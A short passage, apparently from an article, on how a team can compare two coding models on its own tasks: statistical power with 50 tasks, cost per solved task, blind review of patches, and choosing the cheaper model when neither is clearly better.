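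With 50 tasks and five attempts each, a team can expect to detect a difference in success rate of about 13 points. That is enough to show that a model is badly suited to the team's language or tools, but not to confirm a lead as small as those Alibaba reports on SWE-bench. The team can use the same runs to measure tokens, time and cost per solved task, which may differ much more than the success rates. A developer can also read a sample of the patches, without knowing which model wrote them, and judge how much correction each one needs. If neither model is clearly ahead after that, the team can reasonably choose the one that is cheaper to run.
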